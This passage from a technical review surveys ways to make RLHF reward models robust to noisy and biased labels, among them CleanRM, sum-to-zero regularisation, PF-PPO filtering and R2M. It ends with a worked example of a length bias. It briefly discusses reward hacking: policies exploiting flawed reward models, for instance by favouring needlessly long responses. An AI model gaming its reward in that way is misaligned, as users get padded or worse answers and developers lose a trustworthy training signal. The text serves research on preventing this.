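Flips therefore scale the loss down and add a constant, but they don't change which reward model minimises it, as long as e is below one half. However, the sigmoid loss recovers only the order of responses. It keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, whether 60% or 99% of annotators prefer the chosen response, so the size of the fitted gap is a poor guide to the strength of the preference.

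### A few clean labels for uneven noise

A single flip rate is a poor description of noise that concentrates on difficult responses. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate separate error rates for each response, using a small set of clean labels. Their method works on single responses labelled good (1) or bad (0):

1. Set aside clean labels for 5% of the training data.
2. Train a small network to predict two rates for each response: m, the chance that annotators label it bad when it is good, and f, the chance that they label it good when it is bad.
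3. Calculate a recovered label for each noisy one, (label − f) / (1 − f − m). Cai and colleagues' backward correction uses the same formula for verifier rewards, but with fixed rates.
4. Match the recovered labels to the clean ones by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest overall pairing. Pairing two items costs more if their labels differ or if their texts differ in meaning. Adjust the predicted rates to lower the total cost.
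5. Train the reward model with a loss that uses these rates to cancel the errors on average. For a response labelled good, it is [(1 − f) · loss(good) − m · loss(bad)] / (1 − f − m).

Pan and colleagues simulated noise that varied from response to response, then tested the reward models on clean labels. The table gives R², the share of variation in those labels that the models' scores explain. A negative R² means the scores predict the labels worse than always guessing the average would.

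| Reward model | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate rates for each response | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

They then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two policies with GRPO. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, the safety score rose from 0.665 to 0.794 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.522 to 0.696 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both policies also improved on two other safety tests.

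The uncorrected reward model had no access to the clean labels, so part of the gain may come from having them. TrainRef, the strongest competing method with access to them, reached 0.749 on HarmBench with Qwen, achieving about two thirds of the full gain. Comparison with a policy trained entirely on clean labels would show how much of the damage remained.

The clean labels are the main cost. A clean set containing 5% of a 118,000-sample dataset needs about 5,900 labels. In tests on UltraFeedback, the benefit levelled off at around 60% of the clean set, so labelling 3% of the data may be enough.

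### A penalty for reward models that fail on new responses

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that reward models rank responses less accurately when the responses come from language models not represented in the training data. They trained reward models on 51,200 UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from 17 language models and labels from a gold reward model. On new prompts answered by the same 17 models, an ordinary reward model's rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.705 with the gold rankings. When four other models wrote the responses, the correlation fell to 0.587.

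Their repair, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds one term to the ordinary loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · (average score of all responses in the batch)²

The ordinary loss lets the average score drift, and the new term pulls it towards zero. Hong and colleagues argue that the term also restrains extreme scores, which they link to overfitting, but this explanation is less secure than their results because the formula doesn't restrain extreme scores directly. For example, a batch with scores of 10 and −10 averages zero, so it incurs no penalty. The gradient in the paper is proportional to each response's own score, which would fit a penalty on squared scores rather than the printed formula.

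The regularised reward model agreed best with the gold reward model on every combination of familiar and new prompts and responders. Hong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with RLOO against each kind of reward model. The gold score stopped improving halfway through training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the regularised one. Since the two runs differed in the reward model, this supports the claim that the reward model caused the stall.

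A larger test compared two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one regularised and one ordinary. The policy trained with the regularised model wrote 40% shorter responses and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than the policy trained with the ordinary one. The ordinary model was a published checkpoint, so the two reward models may have differed in more than the penalty.

The penalty adds almost no computing time, but λ needs tuning. On RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increased accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% and lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tested a similar penalty on the two scores in each pair but left it out of the final recipe.

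### Filtering out unreliable scores

Some reward models are accurate at the extremes of their range but unreliable in the middle. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern from a comparison of rewards for Python programs with test results. Its method, PF-PPO, was an early attempt to train only on the more reliable scores. PF-PPO samples several responses to each prompt, ranks them by reward and passes a selection to PPO. One filter takes half its selection from the top-ranked responses and half at random from the rest. Another takes equal numbers of top-ranked and bottom-ranked responses.

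The table gives the percentage of programming problems that 6.7-billion-parameter policies solved on the first attempt:

| Responses used for training | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per prompt | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| Several, unfiltered | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| Top only | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| Top and random others | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| Top and bottom | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

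The unfiltered run with several responses is the fairest comparison, and the best filter beat it by only 0.9 to 3.2 points. On LeetCode, 3.2 points is about five problems out of 160. Keeping only the top responses did badly, probably because the policy also needs poor responses to learn what to avoid.

Filtering also helped when the reward came from an answer key. On Ape210K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8% with the answer key and from 84.1% to 86.2% with a learned reward model. An answer key has no unreliable middle range, so much of the benefit there must come from something else. Filtering changes the policy's training data rather than the reward, so even a clear improvement would be only indirect evidence of a reward fault.

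Choosing a filter for PF-PPO requires some responses of known quality. Zhang and colleagues recommend a filter whose selected responses show a close linear relation between reward and actual score. They used no more compute per iteration than unfiltered PPO. In a broader test with a different model, accuracy changes ranged from −0.2 to +2.3 points across eight kinds of task, and coding did not improve.

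A more recent method, R2M (2026), applies the idea of trusting extreme scores to training the reward model itself. It uses the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group as new training pairs.

### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses it was trained on. Iterated RLHF deals with this by collecting new labels in every round, which is expensive. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, introduced R2M to update the reward model without new labels. Each training step works as follows:

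1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt. The reward model receives their text and the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers inside the network from which it predicts each token.
2. A small attention module combines the hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the text. Their influence grows during training.
3. The policy trains on the resulting scores in the usual way.
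4. In each group, the highest-scoring response becomes "chosen" and the lowest-scoring one "rejected". The attention module and final scoring layer train on these pairs, with an extra term that widens the gaps between scores. The rest of the reward model stays fixed.

Huang and colleagues found that adding R2M to RLOO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5% for Llama3-8B and from 21.9% to 24.8% for Qwen2.5-3B. In a summarisation test with Pythia-2.8B, R2M raised the unadjusted win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. They report that R2M needs little extra computing time or memory.

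Replacing the hidden states with random numbers gave Llama a win rate of only 25.4%, so the information in them mattered. Updating only the scoring layer, without hidden states, gave 31.0%. On summarisation, updating only that layer lowered the win rate to 66.9%, which shows that a reward model can get worse by training on its own outputs. R2M policies also had higher KL divergence, so without a comparison at equal KL, it is unclear how much of the gain came from more accurate scores.

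Another option is to keep the policy to outputs that the reward model can still score accurately. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises large gradients during training. With weak reward models, this worked better than a KL penalty or periodic resets of the reference policy. Like filtering, it leaves the reward unchanged, so its success doesn't show what is wrong with the reward model.

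### Which outcomes each repair improved

The table compares these repairs with others from earlier sections. An empty cell means the experiments described so far did not test that outcome.

| Repair | Performance on new prompts | Calibration | Learning speed during RLHF | Learning a new task afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-corrected loss, Wang and colleagues | Best-of-20 win rate up 2.3 to 8.5 points | | | |
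| Clean labels, Pan and colleagues | Safety scores up 0.11 to 0.23 | | | |
| Sum-to-zero penalty, Hong and colleagues | Win rate 7% higher | | | |
| Filtering, Zhang and colleagues | Best filter up 0.9 to 3.2 points on code | | | |
| Updated reward model, Huang and colleagues | Length-adjusted win rate up 2.9 to 6.1 points | | | |
| PPO-M | | ECE from 0.459 to 0.375 | | |
| PPO-C | | ECE from 0.459 to 0.334 | | |
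| Cai and colleagues' correction for verifiers | General test scores within half a point of the clean run | | | |
| El Mansouri and colleagues' correction | Up to 6.7 points in mathematics | | | |
| Raising reward variance within groups | | | Gold reward rose faster | |

The first column covers scores on new prompts of any kind, so it doesn't show whether a repair improves generalisation in particular.

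### A worked choice: random flips and a length bias

Suppose a team finds that 20% of its preference labels flip at random and that its annotators also favour long responses. For one prompt, 62% of careful readers would choose the short response, which is better, and this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. The annotators' bias adds 0.8 to the long response's score, so 57% of them prefer it. Random flips then reduce the long response's share of the labels to 54%.

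A correction for random flips recovers what the annotators preferred before the flips, and that preference already includes the bias. The table shows the result for a policy that starts by writing each response half the time, with β at 0.25:

| Reward | Gap in favour of the long response | Long responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| Careful readers' preferences | −0.50 | 12% |
| Annotators' labels, ordinary loss | 0.18 | 67% |
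| Annotators' labels, corrected for flips | 0.30 | 77% |

The correction makes the policy's length problem worse because it enlarges the biased gap along with the real ones. It assumes that, for every kind of pair, fewer than half the labels are wrong, but on this pair the bias alone has the same effect as an 80% flip rate.

A symmetric loss would also favour the long response, because most labels do. PF-PPO and R2M rely on the reward model's ranking, so they would treat an overrated long response as a good example. Dividing rewards by the logarithm of response length is a simple alternative, but it brought no improvement in *BaseReward*.

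The team should therefore repair the length bias first:

1. Ask careful readers to relabel about 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, with instructions to ignore length unless it makes the response more useful. Compare their choices with the original labels, grouped by difference in length. The original annotators' repeat labels can't replace this step, because biased annotators may be perfectly consistent.
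2. Make copies of some responses with padding that adds nothing, and train the reward model to score the originals higher. This adapts PPO-M's method of pairing copies that differ only in stated confidence. Include careful labels on pairs where the longer response is better, so that the reward model doesn't learn to penalise all length.
3. Train four reward models: one with no repair, one with the length repair, one with the noise-corrected loss and one with both. Rescale their scores to a common spread.
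4. Train policies against each reward model and compare them as in the controlled experiment described earlier, both at equal KL divergence and after equal numbers of steps.
5. Measure gold reward on familiar and unfamiliar prompts, ECE, the number of steps needed to reach a set gold reward, and how often responses are needlessly long. Use careful human judgements for part of the evaluation, in case the gold reward model also favours length.

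CleanRM could replace the padded copies if the team has labels on single responses, because its error rates can vary with length. Its clean labels would have to come from people without the length bias.

If the length repair reduces needless length and raises gold reward, the length bias was doing harm. The team should keep the noise-corrected loss only if adding it to the length repair improves results further. At a flip rate of 20%, a large dataset may already average out most of the noise, in which case the correction could add little except overconfidence.
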